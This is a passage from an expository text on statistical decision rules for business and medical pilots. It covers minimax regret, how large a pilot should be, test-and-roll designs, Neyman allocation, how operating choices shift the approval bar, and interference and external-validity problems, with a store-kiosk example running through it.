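Consistency isn't much of an achievement for a Bayesian either, because any prior provides it, even an absurd one. A chain that believed in a gain or loss of exactly $7,500 would be consistent. The least favourable prior is a problem because nobody believes it, and a careless Bayesian can also choose a prior that nobody believes.

Disagreeing with a significance test does not by itself make a rule bad. Suppose the chain's record of past changes puts its Bayesian bar at $20,000. After an estimate of +$18,000, a 5% test would approve the kiosks and the Bayesian rule would reject them. The minimax regret rule disagreed with the test in the same way in the Saudi subgroups, but here the chain could defend the rejection by pointing to its past pilots. If its prior came from a manager's hunch, that defence would be much weaker, and a guarantee that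 needs no prior would look better.

### Where the dispute changes the decision

In the retail chain's pilot, which has two options and two groups of twenty stores, minimax regret and as-if optimisation both follow the sign of the estimate, and so does a Bayesian who thinks gains and losses equally likely. The vote and the empirical success rule give different answers when the groups end up unequal and successes are either rare or nearly universal. Chernoff's reversal requires at least three options, so it could affect a chain comparing several kiosk designs.

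The number of decisions also matters. A regulator who applies one published rule to hundreds of drugs will get roughly the rule's average results, while a chain that decides about kiosks only once has more reason to ask what its one estimate implies.

A good record of past changes matters most in the kiosk example, because such a record can move the Bayesian bar far from zero when the pilot is small.

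## How large the pilot should be

The choice of bar matters most when the pilot is small, so one remedy is a larger pilot. Medical researchers treat running a large enough trial almost as a duty. Critics quoted by Manski and Tetenov call underpowered trials "scientifically useless" and therefore unethical, because they expose patients to risk without properly testing anything. Others object to trials that are too large, which put extra patients at risk and cost more.

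The chain's 40-store pilot looks defective by this standard. If kiosks gain $10,000 per store, a significance test would detect the gain only 17% of the time. But the estimate would be positive 84% of the time, so a chain that adopted kiosks whenever the estimate was positive would usually choose correctly. Whether low power is a defect or a sensible way to save money depends on the pilot's purpose and the cost of a larger one.

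### Sizing by power and sizing by regret

The usual power calculation starts from a significance level, a power and the smallest effect worth finding. For the chain, it gave 164 stores per group, or 328 of its 400 stores.

Manski and Tetenov start instead from a tolerated loss, ε, and choose the smallest trial that keeps maximum regret below it. They assume that the decision maker will adopt whichever option does better in the trial. In the normal model, the maximum regret of that rule is 0.17 standard errors, so the size follows directly:

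participants per group = (0.17/ε)² × (σ₁² + σ₀²)

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome under the two options. If the chain tolerates an expected loss of $1,000 per store, it needs 59 stores in each group, or 118 in all.

In *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019), Manski and Tetenov applied this approach to a completed trial. The patients had melanoma, a skin cancer, that had spread to a lymph node. The trial compared surgically removing the other nearby nodes with monitoring them by ultrasound. The investigators wanted an 83% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in three-year survival, and enrolled 1,939 patients.

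A power of 83% leaves a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference. Manski and Tetenov infer that the investigators accepted a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085, and use that as ε. (This error rate equals the constant 0.17 in the formula only by coincidence.) They also count lymphedema, a lasting swelling that surgery can cause. Based on a survey of patients, they deduct 0.2 for it on a scale where surviving is worth 1 and dying 0.

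The formula gives their answer if the outcomes are as variable as they could be. Under observation, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, when half the patients survive. After surgery, outcomes can run from −0.2 to 1, so it is at most 0.6. The trial therefore needs

(0.17/0.0085)² × (0.6² + 0.5²) = 400 × 0.61 = 244 patients per group

or 488 in total, a quarter of the number enrolled.

Under the investigators' assumptions, a trial of 488 patients would have had only about 31% power. But if the survival rates really differed by 5 points, the treatment with the higher rate would have come out ahead in the trial about 93% of the time. The power is low more because the significance test is strict than because the trial provides little information.

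The smaller trial is good enough only if doctors choose whichever treatment did better in it. If they switched treatments only when the difference exceeded 1.96 standard errors, the maximum regret with 244 patients per group would be about 0.05, six times the tolerated loss. An investigator who expects journals and guideline committees to insist on significance therefore has a good reason to run the larger trial, even if they are wrong to insist. Manski and Tetenov also limit their argument to treatments already in use. Trials for drug approval raise the problem of sponsors' incentives.

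Choosing the tolerated loss, ε, takes as much judgement as choosing the smallest effect worth finding. In an earlier paper, Manski and Tetenov suggest setting ε equal to the smallest difference that matters to patients, which makes very small trials acceptable. For a yes-or-no outcome, a tolerated loss of 5 percentage points requires six patients per group, and one of 15 points requires one per group. Few doctors would accept a worst-case average loss as large as the smallest difference they care about. Setting ε to that difference multiplied by an acceptable chance of missing it, as in the melanoma example, is stricter and easier to defend. In *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, Tetenov (2017) mentions a suspicion that researchers often choose the smallest important difference afterwards, to justify the sample they could get. Researchers could also choose ε afterwards for the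 same reason.

If the organisation will decide separately for different groups, it also has to divide the pilot among them. Manski and Tetenov's guarantees for the population as a whole are tightest when each group's sample is proportional to its population share raised to the power 2/3. If 320 of the chain's stores are in suburbs and 80 in cities, a pilot of 40 should include about 11 city stores, instead of the 8 that would match their share of the chain. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* also finds that the pilot should oversample small groups.

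### Counting the pilot's own cost

Manski and Tetenov's sample size does not depend on how many people the decision will affect. It would be 244 patients per group whether a cancer had 1,000 patients or a million. With 1,000 patients, the trial would enroll nearly half of them, and half of those enrolled would get the worse treatment.

A test-and-roll design counts this cost. An organisation has N units, tries the change on half of m of them while the other half keep the status quo, and then gives the better performer to the remaining N − m. If every pilot unit stays with the option it received, total regret is

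regret = m|Δ|/2 + (N − m)|Δ| × chance of picking the worse option

A larger pilot raises the first term and lowers the chance of a mistake in the second. The next table gives the total for the chain's 400 stores, in thousands of dollars a year, assuming the chain follows the sign of the estimate.

| Stores in the pilot | Effect of $2,000 either way | Effect of $10,000 either way | Effect of $20,000 either way |
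|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 343 | 771 | 564 |
| 80 | 329 | 652 | 815 |
| 132 | 324 | 753 | 1,321 |
| 328 | 369 | 1,642 | 3,280 |

The best of these sizes is 132 stores if the effect is small, 80 if it is medium and 40 if it is large. A small pilot is usually enough to detect a large effect, so the chain gains little from testing in more stores and loses a lot in each store with the worse option.

The pilot of 328 stores, the size from the power calculation, does worse than the pilot of 132 in every column. This is true of any effect, and the reason lies in what happens when effects are small. The chance of a mistake is then close to a half, and it falls in proportion to the effect divided by the standard error:

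chance of picking the worse option ≈ 1/2 − 0.4 × |Δ|/s

where 0.4 is the height of the standard normal curve at zero. If the outcome has the same standard deviation σ under both options, s = 2σ/√m. Substituting both into the regret formula gives

regret ≈ N|Δ|/2 − (0.2 × Δ²/σ) × (N − m)√m

The first term is the regret of choosing by coin toss, and the pilot's size does not affect it. The second is what the pilot saves, and it is largest when (N − m)√m is largest. The more units in the pilot, the better the decision, but the fewer units left to benefit from it. The slope of (N − m)√m is

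N/(2√m) − (3/2)√m

which is zero at m = N/3. The best pilot for a very small effect therefore uses a third of the population.

### A ceiling of one third

In *How Much to Experiment?*, the economists Kentaro Kawato and Shosei Sakaguchi prove that a third of the population is also the most that any pilot should use. A pilot larger than N/3 has higher regret than one of exactly N/3, whatever the size of the effect and however noisy the outcome. They compare the regret added by enlarging the pilot slightly with the regret avoided through a better final decision. Once the pilot reaches N/3, the added regret is greater for every possible effect.

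No pilot of N/3 or smaller can be ruled out in this way. Of any two such sizes, the smaller has lower regret if the effect is large enough, and the larger has lower regret if the effect is small enough. The result assumes the normal model, groups of equal size and a rollout that follows the sign of the estimate, but it requires no prior and no limit on the possible effects.

Two designs that seem natural exceed this limit. One tests half the population, and the other divides it into three equal parts for the change, the status quo and the rollout.

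The ceiling is less useful for ruling out small pilots, because even a pilot of two stores falls below it. To narrow the range, an organisation has to know something about the signal-to-noise ratio, which Kawato and Sakaguchi define as |Δ| divided by √(σ₁² + σ₀²). For a population of 20,000 and a ratio between 0.05 and 0.20, the sizes worth considering run from 402 to 2,622, or 2% to 13% of the population.

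Minimax regret can select a single pilot size only with further assumptions. If effects can be arbitrarily large, the half of the pilot that gets the worse option can lose any amount, so every size has infinite maximum regret. If the effects have a limit but the noise does not, every size has the same maximum regret. With limits on both, the selected size depends heavily on the limit for the effect. Kawato and Sakaguchi calculated these sizes for outcomes with standard deviations of 2 and 4.

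| Population | Pilot if no effect exceeds 1 | Pilot if no effect exceeds 3 | Pilot if no effect exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 30 | 12 |
| 500 | 100 | 56 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 86 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 534 | 244 | 106 |

The table measures effects relative to the noise, so an effect of 1 corresponds to about $10,000 per store for the kiosks. A chain of 500 stores should test kiosks in 100 of them if it is sure that kiosks cannot gain or lose more than $10,000 per store, in 56 if the limit is $30,000, and in 24 if it is $100,000. A chain that allows for larger effects should run a smaller pilot, because the worst case is then that the pilot itself puts many stores on a very bad option.

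### A job-training programme

Kawato and Sakaguchi tested the ceiling in simulations based on a randomised evaluation of job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act. The 9,872 participants' earnings over 30 months had a standard deviation of about $16,000 to $17,000, while access to training raised average earnings by only $356 after subtracting its cost. The simulations used this gain as the true effect and drew new participants at random from the original data.

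The next table gives regret as a share of what the population would lose if everyone got the worse option. Choosing by coin toss would give 50%.

| Population | Size of the pilot | Regret | Chance of rolling out the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 332 (a third) | 42.9% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 | 500 (half) | 45.9% | 41.3% |
| 1,000 | 666 (two thirds) | 47.9% | 39.7% |
| 20,000 | 6,666 (a third) | 28.2% | 18.7% |
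| 20,000 | 10,000 (half) | 31.9% | 14.5% |
| 20,000 | 13,334 (two thirds) | 36.1% | 10.6% |

The larger pilots lead to fewer mistaken rollout decisions but higher regret. For a population of 20,000, regret is about $2.0 million with a third of the population in the pilot and $2.6 million with two thirds.

A power calculation would not help this agency, because detecting a gain of $356 with 80% power would require enrolling about 68,000 people, more than three times the larger population. With 1,000 people, the best pilot has only about a 4% chance of producing an estimate above 1.96 standard errors. That pilot is still better than a coin toss, but only by about $25,000 in total.

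The one-third rule works well in this example because the effect is tiny compared with the noise. If the signal-to-noise ratio were 0.20 and the population 5,000, the best pilot would have 279 people. A pilot of 1,667, a third of the population, would have more than four times the regret. An organisation that expects large effects should keep its pilot well below the one-third ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the kind of decision. It falls below N/3 if the rollout gives each person the option that seems best for people like them and estimates of individual effects improve slowly with more data. With three or more options, there is no ceiling if some outcomes are even slightly noisier than others.

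Finally, the formula assumes that the pilot units keep what they received, as with surgery or an email that a customer has already opened. In the comments on *Test & Roll*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader asked whether a company should deploy the winner to everyone, including the customers it tested. If a chain of stores can switch its pilot stores to the better option after a year, a mistake in the pilot lasts only a year, and testing more than a third of the stores can be worthwhile.

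### The size that maximises profit

An organisation with a record of past experiments can choose one size from the range. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, the paper that the blog post discusses, derived a formula for marketing tests. They assume that the average response to each option comes from the same normal distribution, so neither option is the favourite beforehand. If r is the standard deviation of individual responses divided by the standard deviation of that distribution, the most profitable test has

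customers per group = √(N × r²/4 + (3r²/4)²) − 3r²/4

If past options hardly differ, r is very large and the formula approaches N/6 per group, or a third of the population in total. Kawato and Sakaguchi found the same ceiling without a prior. If the population is large compared with r², the formula is close to r√N/2, so quadrupling the population about doubles the size of the test.

Feit and Berman fitted the distribution to 2,101 past website tests. The average click rate was 68%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across page versions. Since each visitor either clicks or does not, individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.466, and r is about 15.5. For a page that expects 100,000 visitors, the formula gives 2,284 visitors per group. A conventional test, designed to detect a 2% rise in clicks with 80% power, would need 18,468 per group.

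The small test picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the large one. But it produces more clicks on average, 69,536 against 69,060, because the large test shows the worse page to about 18,000 people before anyone acts on the result. Choosing a page at random would produce 68,000 clicks, and always knowing the better page would produce 69,693. The small test therefore captures about 91% of the possible gain over choosing at random, although it has only about a 16% chance of detecting a 2% rise at the conventional significance level.

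The gap is far wider in their advertising example, where a campaign that can reach a million people should test 11,391 in each group, but a power calculation gives about 4.8 million per group.

The same formula also applies to the kiosk pilot. If the effects of past changes averaged zero with a standard deviation of $10,000, the chain should test about 64 stores. If their standard deviation was $5,000, it should test about 95. The 40-store pilot is therefore somewhat too small, but its regret is much closer to the minimum than that of a 328-store pilot. In the website example, Feit and Berman found that a test too small by a given number of visitors loses more than one too large by the same number. A chain unsure of its prior should therefore choose the larger figure.

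These sizes rely on assumptions that favour small tests. The model assumes that switching pages costs nothing, so adopting a new version that is no better does no harm. The normal distribution also fits poorly at companies such as Bing, where a few ideas have very large effects. The company has to estimate how many visitors will see the chosen page before a redesign replaces it.

Feit and Berman also allow the two options to have different priors. A retailer that mails catalogues had run 30 earlier tests, in which customers who received a catalogue usually spent more. Withholding catalogues from many customers would be expensive, so the most profitable test mails 1,884 customers and leaves out only 588. This gives marketers a reason to use small holdout groups, as they often do, even though a power calculation does not support them when responses in the two groups are equally variable.

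A company could instead run a bandit, shifting visitors towards the better page as results arrive. In the website example this would add only 136 clicks. One author commented on the blog post that many companies had tried bandits and given up, because showing different visitors different pages indefinitely caused other problems, such as customer service staff not knowing what a customer had seen.

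Medical researchers studied the same trade-off earlier. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* picks the size that gives the highest total expected benefit to patients in the trial and everyone treated afterwards. If a trial has large fixed costs, the best size may be zero. In an example in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, earlier evidence makes a new treatment very likely to be worth its cost, and a trial costs at least $1 million. When fewer than about 3,000 patients need treatment, the best decision is to approve the treatment without a trial. For larger populations, the best trial size again grows roughly with the square root of N.

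### Pilots that shape a larger trial

Researchers sometimes run a pilot to plan a larger trial rather than to decide on a rollout. They may be testing questionnaires or logistics, but the pilot's data can also help them divide the main trial's participants between the two groups. The ideal division depends on which option's outcomes vary more.

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, measures regret here as excess variance, the extra random error in the main trial's estimate compared with the best possible division. If a share π of participants gets the change, the variance is proportional to

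σ₁²/π + σ₀²/(1 − π)

which is lowest when π = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₀). This rule, the Neyman allocation, puts more participants in the noisier group. Compared with it, an even split has an excess variance of

((σ₁ − σ₀)/(σ₁ + σ₀))²

Suppose yearly profits have a standard deviation of $40,000 in stores with kiosks and $24,000 in the others. For a given number of stores, the most precise trial would put kiosks in 62.5% of them. An even split would raise the variance of the estimate by 6.25%, so the chain would need 6.25% more stores for the same precision. Even if one group's standard deviation were twice the other's, an even split would require only about 11% more stores.

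The chain would have to estimate the two standard deviations from its pilot, and estimates from a small pilot are poor. If by chance all the pilot stores with kiosks earned the same profit, the formula would assign no stores to get kiosks in the main trial, which then could not measure the effect. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, prove that dividing the main trial according to pilot estimates can give a less precise result than an even split, however large the main trial. This happens when the two groups are about equally variable or when outcomes have many extreme values.

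Yamin proposes calculating a confidence interval for each standard deviation and applying the Neyman formula to the midpoints. A small pilot gives wide intervals with similar midpoints, so the division stays close to even. As the pilot grows, the intervals shrink and the division moves towards the ideal one. Using the midpoints minimizes the worst-case regret over all standard deviations within the intervals.

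In simulations based on four field experiments, Yamin compared the three methods with pilots of 30 to 500 people. With a pilot of 30, using the estimates directly had an infinite average loss in six of the nine settings. The loss from Yamin's rule never exceeded that of an even split by more than 0.09 percentage points. With a pilot of 500, the rule captured 81% of the possible gain in an experiment with several treatments, and 47% in one that first divided participants into subgroups.

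With only two options, however, the even split was never more than 0.84% worse than the ideal split. Yamin suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) people when the total sample is n, or about 100 people out of 1,000. If the analysis leaves out the pilot's data, this uses a tenth of the sample to reduce the variance by less than 1%. Most researchers seem to use their pilots for other purposes. Economists registered 10,905 trials between 2016 and 2025. They reported a pilot for 991 of these, but reported using it to set the division between groups for only 24.

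## When a rollout brings decisions on stock, capacity and prices

If kiosks raise sales, each store has to order more stock and rearrange its staff, and it usually bases these choices on the same pilot estimate that led to the rollout. The rules so far for setting the bar are based on the assumption that the payoff of a rollout equals the effect, Δ. When stores also choose how much to order, the payoff depends on how well the order fits the true effect and may not rise in proportion to Δ.

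He, Yang and Zhang, who supplied the kiosk example, study how this affects the bar. In their model, Δ is a change's effect on whatever the pilot measures, such as sales, and the company has to calculate the payoff from Δ. The company starts with a normal prior for Δ and runs a pilot. Together these give a posterior mean, M, and a posterior variance, V, which measures how uncertain the company still is. The company then decides whether to roll out the change. If it does, each site makes an operating choice, such as an order quantity, a number of servers or a price.

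### Regret after a correct approval

Suppose kiosks raise a store's yearly sales margin by Δ, but ordering for the wrong level of sales costs money. If the store orders as though the effect were d, its payoff is

payoff = Δ − 0.2 × (d − Δ)²

with everything in units of $10,000 a year. An order based on an effect that is $10,000 too high therefore costs $2,000.

If the stores order for a gain of $10,000, the chain can lose in three ways:

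- Kiosks would gain $5,000 and the chain turns them down. The missed gain is $5,000.
- Kiosks lose $5,000 and the chain installs them. The false approval costs $9,500, of which $5,000 comes from the kiosks and $4,500 from stock that customers never buy.
- Kiosks gain $5,000 and the chain installs them. The approval is right, but the badly tuned orders cost $500.

He, Yang and Zhang call the last of these operational regret. When the payoff is simply Δ, a correct approval has no regret. Badly tuned orders also make a false approval almost twice as costly as an equally large missed gain, even if managers put no extra weight on losses.

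### How curvature moves the bar

Suppose first that the stores keep their old orders, so d is zero and the payoff is Δ − 0.2Δ². If the prior has a standard deviation of $10,000, the same as the standard error of the 40-store pilot, V is 0.5. The average of Δ² under the posterior is M² + V, so

expected payoff = M − 0.2 × (M² + 0.5)

At M = 0 this is −0.10, a loss of $1,000 per store. It reaches zero when M is about 0.10, so the chain should approve the rollout only if it expects kiosks to raise the sales margin by more than about $1,000 per store. With a prior centred on zero, M is half the pilot's estimate, so the estimate must exceed about $2,000. If past changes lost $5,000 on average, the estimate must exceed about $7,000 instead of $5,000.

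For other payoffs, He, Yang and Zhang derive an approximate rule from the slope and curvature (the first and second derivatives) of the payoff at Δ = 0. Near zero, the expected payoff is about slope × M + curvature × V/2, so the company should approve when

M > −(curvature × V) / (2 × slope)

In the example, the slope is 1 and the curvature is −0.4, which gives 0.4 × 0.5/2 = 0.10.

If the payoff is concave (bends downwards), an effect better than expected adds less than an equally large shortfall takes away, so uncertainty lowers the expected payoff and raises the bar above zero. If the payoff is convex (bends upwards), uncertainty raises the expected payoff and lowers the bar below zero. If the payoff is linear, the bar stays at zero.

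Retuning the orders hardly changes the bar in the kiosk example. If the stores order for the posterior mean, their expected payoff is M − 0.2V, which is zero at M = 0.10 ($1,000). The chain expects only a small effect at the bar, so the old and new orders are nearly the same. Retuning matters more when the expected effect is larger. At M = $20,000, it raises the expected payoff from $11,000 to $19,000.

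The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the pilot. With 160 stores instead of 40, V drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and the margin from $1,000 to $400. Even with 40 stores, the margin is modest, requiring a 56% chance that kiosks raise the margin, compared with 50% for a bar of zero.

### Stock, capacity and prices

He, Yang and Zhang work through three kinds of operating choice. In the inventory example, a shop must order stock before it knows demand, which averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 1. Each unit of demand is worth $10, each unsold unit costs $25 and each unit short costs $3. The change raises average demand by an unknown amount.

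If the prior is centred on zero with a variance of 2 and the pilot has ten participants, V is 1/3. The payoff is concave because leftover stock is costly when demand is low and the shop may run out when demand is high. The exact bar is 0.09 units, about 1% of demand. The shop should order 0.19 units fewer than its usual formula gives, because uncertainty about the effect adds to the ordinary variation in demand and leftovers cost more than shortages. If shortages cost more, it should order more than the formula gives.

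The capacity example concerns a technology that speeds up a service, such as order-taking in a restaurant chain. The company estimates the effect on the logarithm of service time, then decides how many servers to provide. The payoff is convex, so the company should adopt the technology even if the posterior mean is slightly negative. For example, if the logarithm of speed is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.5, speed is multiplied by 1.65 or 0.61, an average rise of 13%. With a prior variance of 1, a noise standard deviation of 2 and ten participants, the bar is −0.27 on the log scale.

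The company should then provide more servers than the estimate implies, because average speed is higher than the estimate on the log scale suggests. The paper reaches the opposite conclusion because of a sign error in one derivative.

In the pricing example, a promotion may increase the size of the market. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, neither the bar nor the price needs adjusting. If demand is log-linear, so that each extra dollar on the price cuts demand by the same percentage, the best price does not depend on the promotion's effect. The bar is then −V/2, for the same reason as in the capacity example.

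The next table shows how much the adjustments reduce average regret, compared with approving the rollout whenever its posterior mean is positive and tuning every operating choice to that mean.

| Example | Bar | Operating choice | Cut in regret, 10 participants | Cut in regret, 90 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | above zero | order less if leftovers cost more, otherwise more | 3.7% to 4.6% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
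| Capacity | below zero | more servers | 5.2% to 8.3% | 1.0% to 3.3% |
| Price, linear demand | zero | no change | none | none |
| Price, log-linear demand | below zero | no change | 8.5% to 28.9% | 1.1% to 4.3% |

The largest gains come from the examples on a log scale, where much of the adjustment is due to the choice of units. In the log-linear pricing example, revenue is proportional to sales, so a company that had a posterior mean for the change in sales, rather than in log sales, could approve whenever that mean was positive, with no added margin. In the inventory example, the margin is needed in any units because ordering for the wrong demand loses money.

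### When the two adjustments interact

Correcting the operating choice makes a rollout worth more, so it usually lowers the bar. In the inventory example, the bar drops from 0.089 units to 0.080 once the shop also adjusts its order. Adjusting the order partly replaces raising the bar, because a more careful order reduces the risk that the higher bar guards against. In the capacity example, the bar is already below zero, and choosing the number of servers well lowers it further, from −0.27 to −0.31, so the two adjustments reinforce each other.

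A company that sets the margin and the operating choice separately may therefore get both slightly wrong. He, Yang and Zhang suggest calculating one, then the other, and repeating until neither changes. The company can do this before the pilot because V depends on the pilot's size, not its result. Managers then apply two fixed corrections to the pilot's estimate.

The ideal rule would choose the rollout and the operating choice together after seeing the data, to maximise expected payoff. Fixed corrections match this rule exactly in the inventory and log-linear pricing examples and come within a few thousandths of a percent of it in the capacity example. These cases are favourable because the best operating choice has a simple formula and no limits. The gap might be larger for a store that has fixed shelf space or has to order by the pallet.

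The corrections are small compared with the cost of a common practice that He, Yang and Zhang criticise, in which a company waits for a significant estimate and then uses it to set its operations. Such estimates are too high on average because of the winner's curse. Suppose past changes lost $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the bar is 1.96 standard errors. If the stores base their orders on the raw estimate, badly tuned orders cost about $5,700 per store, more than half the average gain of $10,200. If they use the posterior mean, the cost is $1,000.

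### Earlier work on plugging in estimates

Operations researchers had found similar problems in ordinary inventory planning, where there is no rollout decision. *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics* (2005) points out that estimating demand first and then maximising profit gives a suboptimal policy, and proposes doing both in one step. Akcay, Biller and Tayur (2011), in *Improved Inventory Targets in the Presence of Limited Historical Demand Data*, found the stock target with the lowest expected cost when the company has only a short sales history. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) calls this target an "optimal biased order quantity".

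Plugging in estimates can also make a plan look more profitable than it is. Siegel and Wagner (2021), in *Profit Estimation Error in the Newsvendor Model Under a Parametric Demand Distribution*, give the example of a seller who buys a product for $40 and sells it for $100. The estimate of average demand from ten past observations is 182 units, but the true average is 200. The seller can either place one order or pay extra for the option to order again once demand is clear. With the usual formulas, the forecast profit is $4,253 without the option and $4,100 with it, so the seller turns the option down. After a correction for estimation error, the forecasts are $3,947 without the option and $4,088 with it, so the option is the better choice. At the true average demand, the seller would earn $5,041 with the option and $4,670 without it.

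The usual forecast is too high because it assumes the order matches demand, but the seller chose the order using an uncertain estimate of demand. Estimates of a rollout's payoff are also too high if they assume every store will order correctly. This error matters most for plans that commit the seller to a large order in advance.

With prices, a deliberately biased estimate can earn more. Albert, Biggs and colleagues (2025), in *Post-estimation Adjustments in Data-driven Decision-making with Applications in Pricing*, consider a seller who knows how many customers it would have at a price of zero but has to estimate how fast demand falls as the price rises. An estimate of this price sensitivity that is too low leads to a price that is too high. With linear demand, an estimate 25% too low costs 11% of revenue, but one 25% too high costs only 4%. At 50% too low, the seller sets a price at which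 nobody buys. Albert and colleagues therefore raise the estimate on purpose:

adjusted sensitivity = estimate × (1 + 4 × (standard error / estimate)²)

If the standard error is a tenth of the estimate, the seller raises the estimate by 4% and lowers its price by almost as much. For log-linear demand, the formula uses 3 instead of 4. The usual practice of shrinking noisy estimates towards zero would raise the price and lose revenue. In simulations, the adjustment increased revenue in every setting, with the largest gains when data were scarce. Albert and colleagues do not know whether the adjustment still helps when the assumed shape of the demand curve is wrong.

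This result is consistent with the linear pricing example of He, Yang and Zhang, in which the seller has no reason to adjust its price. In that example, the pilot measures the size of the market, and overestimating it costs the seller as much as underestimating it by the same amount. The right correction depends on both the quantity the pilot measures and the shape of demand.

The yes-or-no decision can go wrong in the same way. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) covers cases where even unlimited data would only narrow the payoff to a range. In one of its examples, the decision depends on the larger of two estimated quantities. This makes the payoff convex, so the average of the larger quantity is higher than the larger of the two averages, and a rule that plugs in the estimates approves too rarely. In an application to young men, the optimal rule was to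 treat them, but the plug-in rule was not to.

Estimating demand first and optimising afterwards can still be a good approach. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared it with integrated methods, which choose the parameters of a demand model to make decisions perform well on past data, even if other parameters would fit the data better. If the model is right and there is enough data, estimating first has lower regret, on average and across the whole range of possible outcomes. If the model is wrong, the integrated methods have lower regret. One common mistake is to fit demand to the company's own prices and ignore its competitors'. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), companies that do this can end up charging more than a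 competitive market would allow.

### Where the assumptions fail

He, Yang and Zhang assume each site makes its operating choice only once. Stores can usually correct their orders after a few weeks of sales. If kiosk stores corrected theirs after one month and the decision covered a year, the chain would bear the cost of bad orders for only a twelfth of the time, and the $1,000 margin would shrink to about $80. Curvature is therefore a good reason to move the bar when the operating choice is hard to undo, such as a building's size or a long staffing contract, but it matters little for weekly orders.

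They also assume that the change has the same effect at every site, although they expect their main conclusions to hold if effects vary. In the inventory example, variation would add a loss that a larger pilot cannot remove, because each shop would still order for the average effect. If effects differed between shops with a standard deviation of 0.5 units and no shop knew its own effect, the bar would be about 0.06 units even after an unlimited pilot. The loss would disappear only as shops learned from their own sales.

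Another assumption is that the company knows how much demand varies and that the change does not alter it. A promotion could easily make demand more variable by attracting customers in bursts. If it raised the standard deviation of demand from 1 unit to 1.5, the extra leftovers and shortages would justify a bar of 0.26 units, about three times the margin for uncertainty about the average. A company should therefore use its pilot to check the spread of sales as well as the average effect.

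Finally, the model assumes that sites do not affect one another. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) explains how this assumption fails when products share a warehouse. If a new policy orders more of the products it covers in a pilot, it leaves less room for the others, so it looks better than it would be if the company applied it to every product.

In price experiments, such interference can reverse the sign of the result. In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) consider a platform that raises the price of half its listings. Some customers switch to the cheaper half, so the increase seems to drive away more business than it would if every price rose. As an illustration, they use published estimates for economy Airbnb listings in Boston, where the cost of a stay is $81.40 and a 1% price rise cuts bookings by 2.33%.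 If that response stays constant, the most profitable price is about $143.

Suppose the listings charge $120, a price at which a small increase would raise profit. By Johari and colleagues' formula, the experiment will still show a fall in profit if a 1% rise in the price of one half increases bookings in the other half by more than about 0.4%. They think a figure near 2% is plausible, although they did not have the true figure or the actual market price. In their simulated markets, a company that kept following such experiments ended up with profits more than 4% below the maximum, even when supply and demand were balanced.

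Adjusting for curvature cannot fix this, because V shrinks as the pilot grows but the interference bias does not. Researchers have developed corrections for specific causes of the bias, including queues, limited capacity and stockouts, according to *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators Under Interference* (2026). Most of these corrections assume a particular model of how the business operates. Johari and colleagues offer a simpler correction for price tests that split listings equally, but it may give a noisier estimate because it uses only the control group's demand.

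## When the pilot does not show what the rollout will do

Interference between sites is one of several reasons a pilot can measure something other than the effect of the rollout. If the 40 pilot stores are unlike the rest of the chain, adding more stores like them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Economists distinguish statistical imprecision, which disappears as data accumulate, from identification problems, which remain however much data there is. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers identification problems the larger difficulty in many studies. When a study has an identification problem, data and credible assumptions may narrow the effect only to a range, which economists call partial identification.

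### Why the effect can change

Pilot sites are often the ones that were easiest to recruit. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, complains that researchers often study convenient populations that differ from the people a policy will treat. Many studies are also too short. A preschool trial that ends when the children are five can't measure whether they go to college or commit crimes. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a long-term trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. Manski (2009), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, argues that incentives for longer studies could limit such problems.

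A rollout may also give people a choice that the pilot did not. In the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment, 67% of the children in the programme later graduated from high school, against 49% of the others. Manski shows that if the government merely offered the programme and let parents decide, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. At worst, every child for whom preschool made a difference would get the wrong option, and only those who would graduate either way would graduate. That group could be as small as 67% + 49% − 100% = 16%. Most parents would probably choose better than that, but the experiment does not show how well.

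The effect of contract teachers in Kenya shrank at scale. Earlier trials run by a charity in western Kenya had raised test scores by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, and the government planned to hire 18,000 of them nationwide. *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) studied the expansion in 192 schools, randomly assigning participating schools to have the programme run by either a charity or the education ministry. An extra teacher raised scores by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity and by about zero under the ministry, although the contracts were identical. A larger trial run only by the charity would have measured the 0.18 more precisely but would not have shown that the effect disappeared under the ministry.

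### A limit on the gap

The simplest model of this gap is

rollout effect = pilot effect + bias

where the bias is unknown but lies between −k and +k. The pilot effect is the true average effect in the pilot stores, and the estimate X varies around it with standard error s. If the chain believes that kiosks could do up to $20,000 a year better or worse per store in the rollout than in the pilot, then k is $20,000. In units of $10,000, s = 1 and k = 2.

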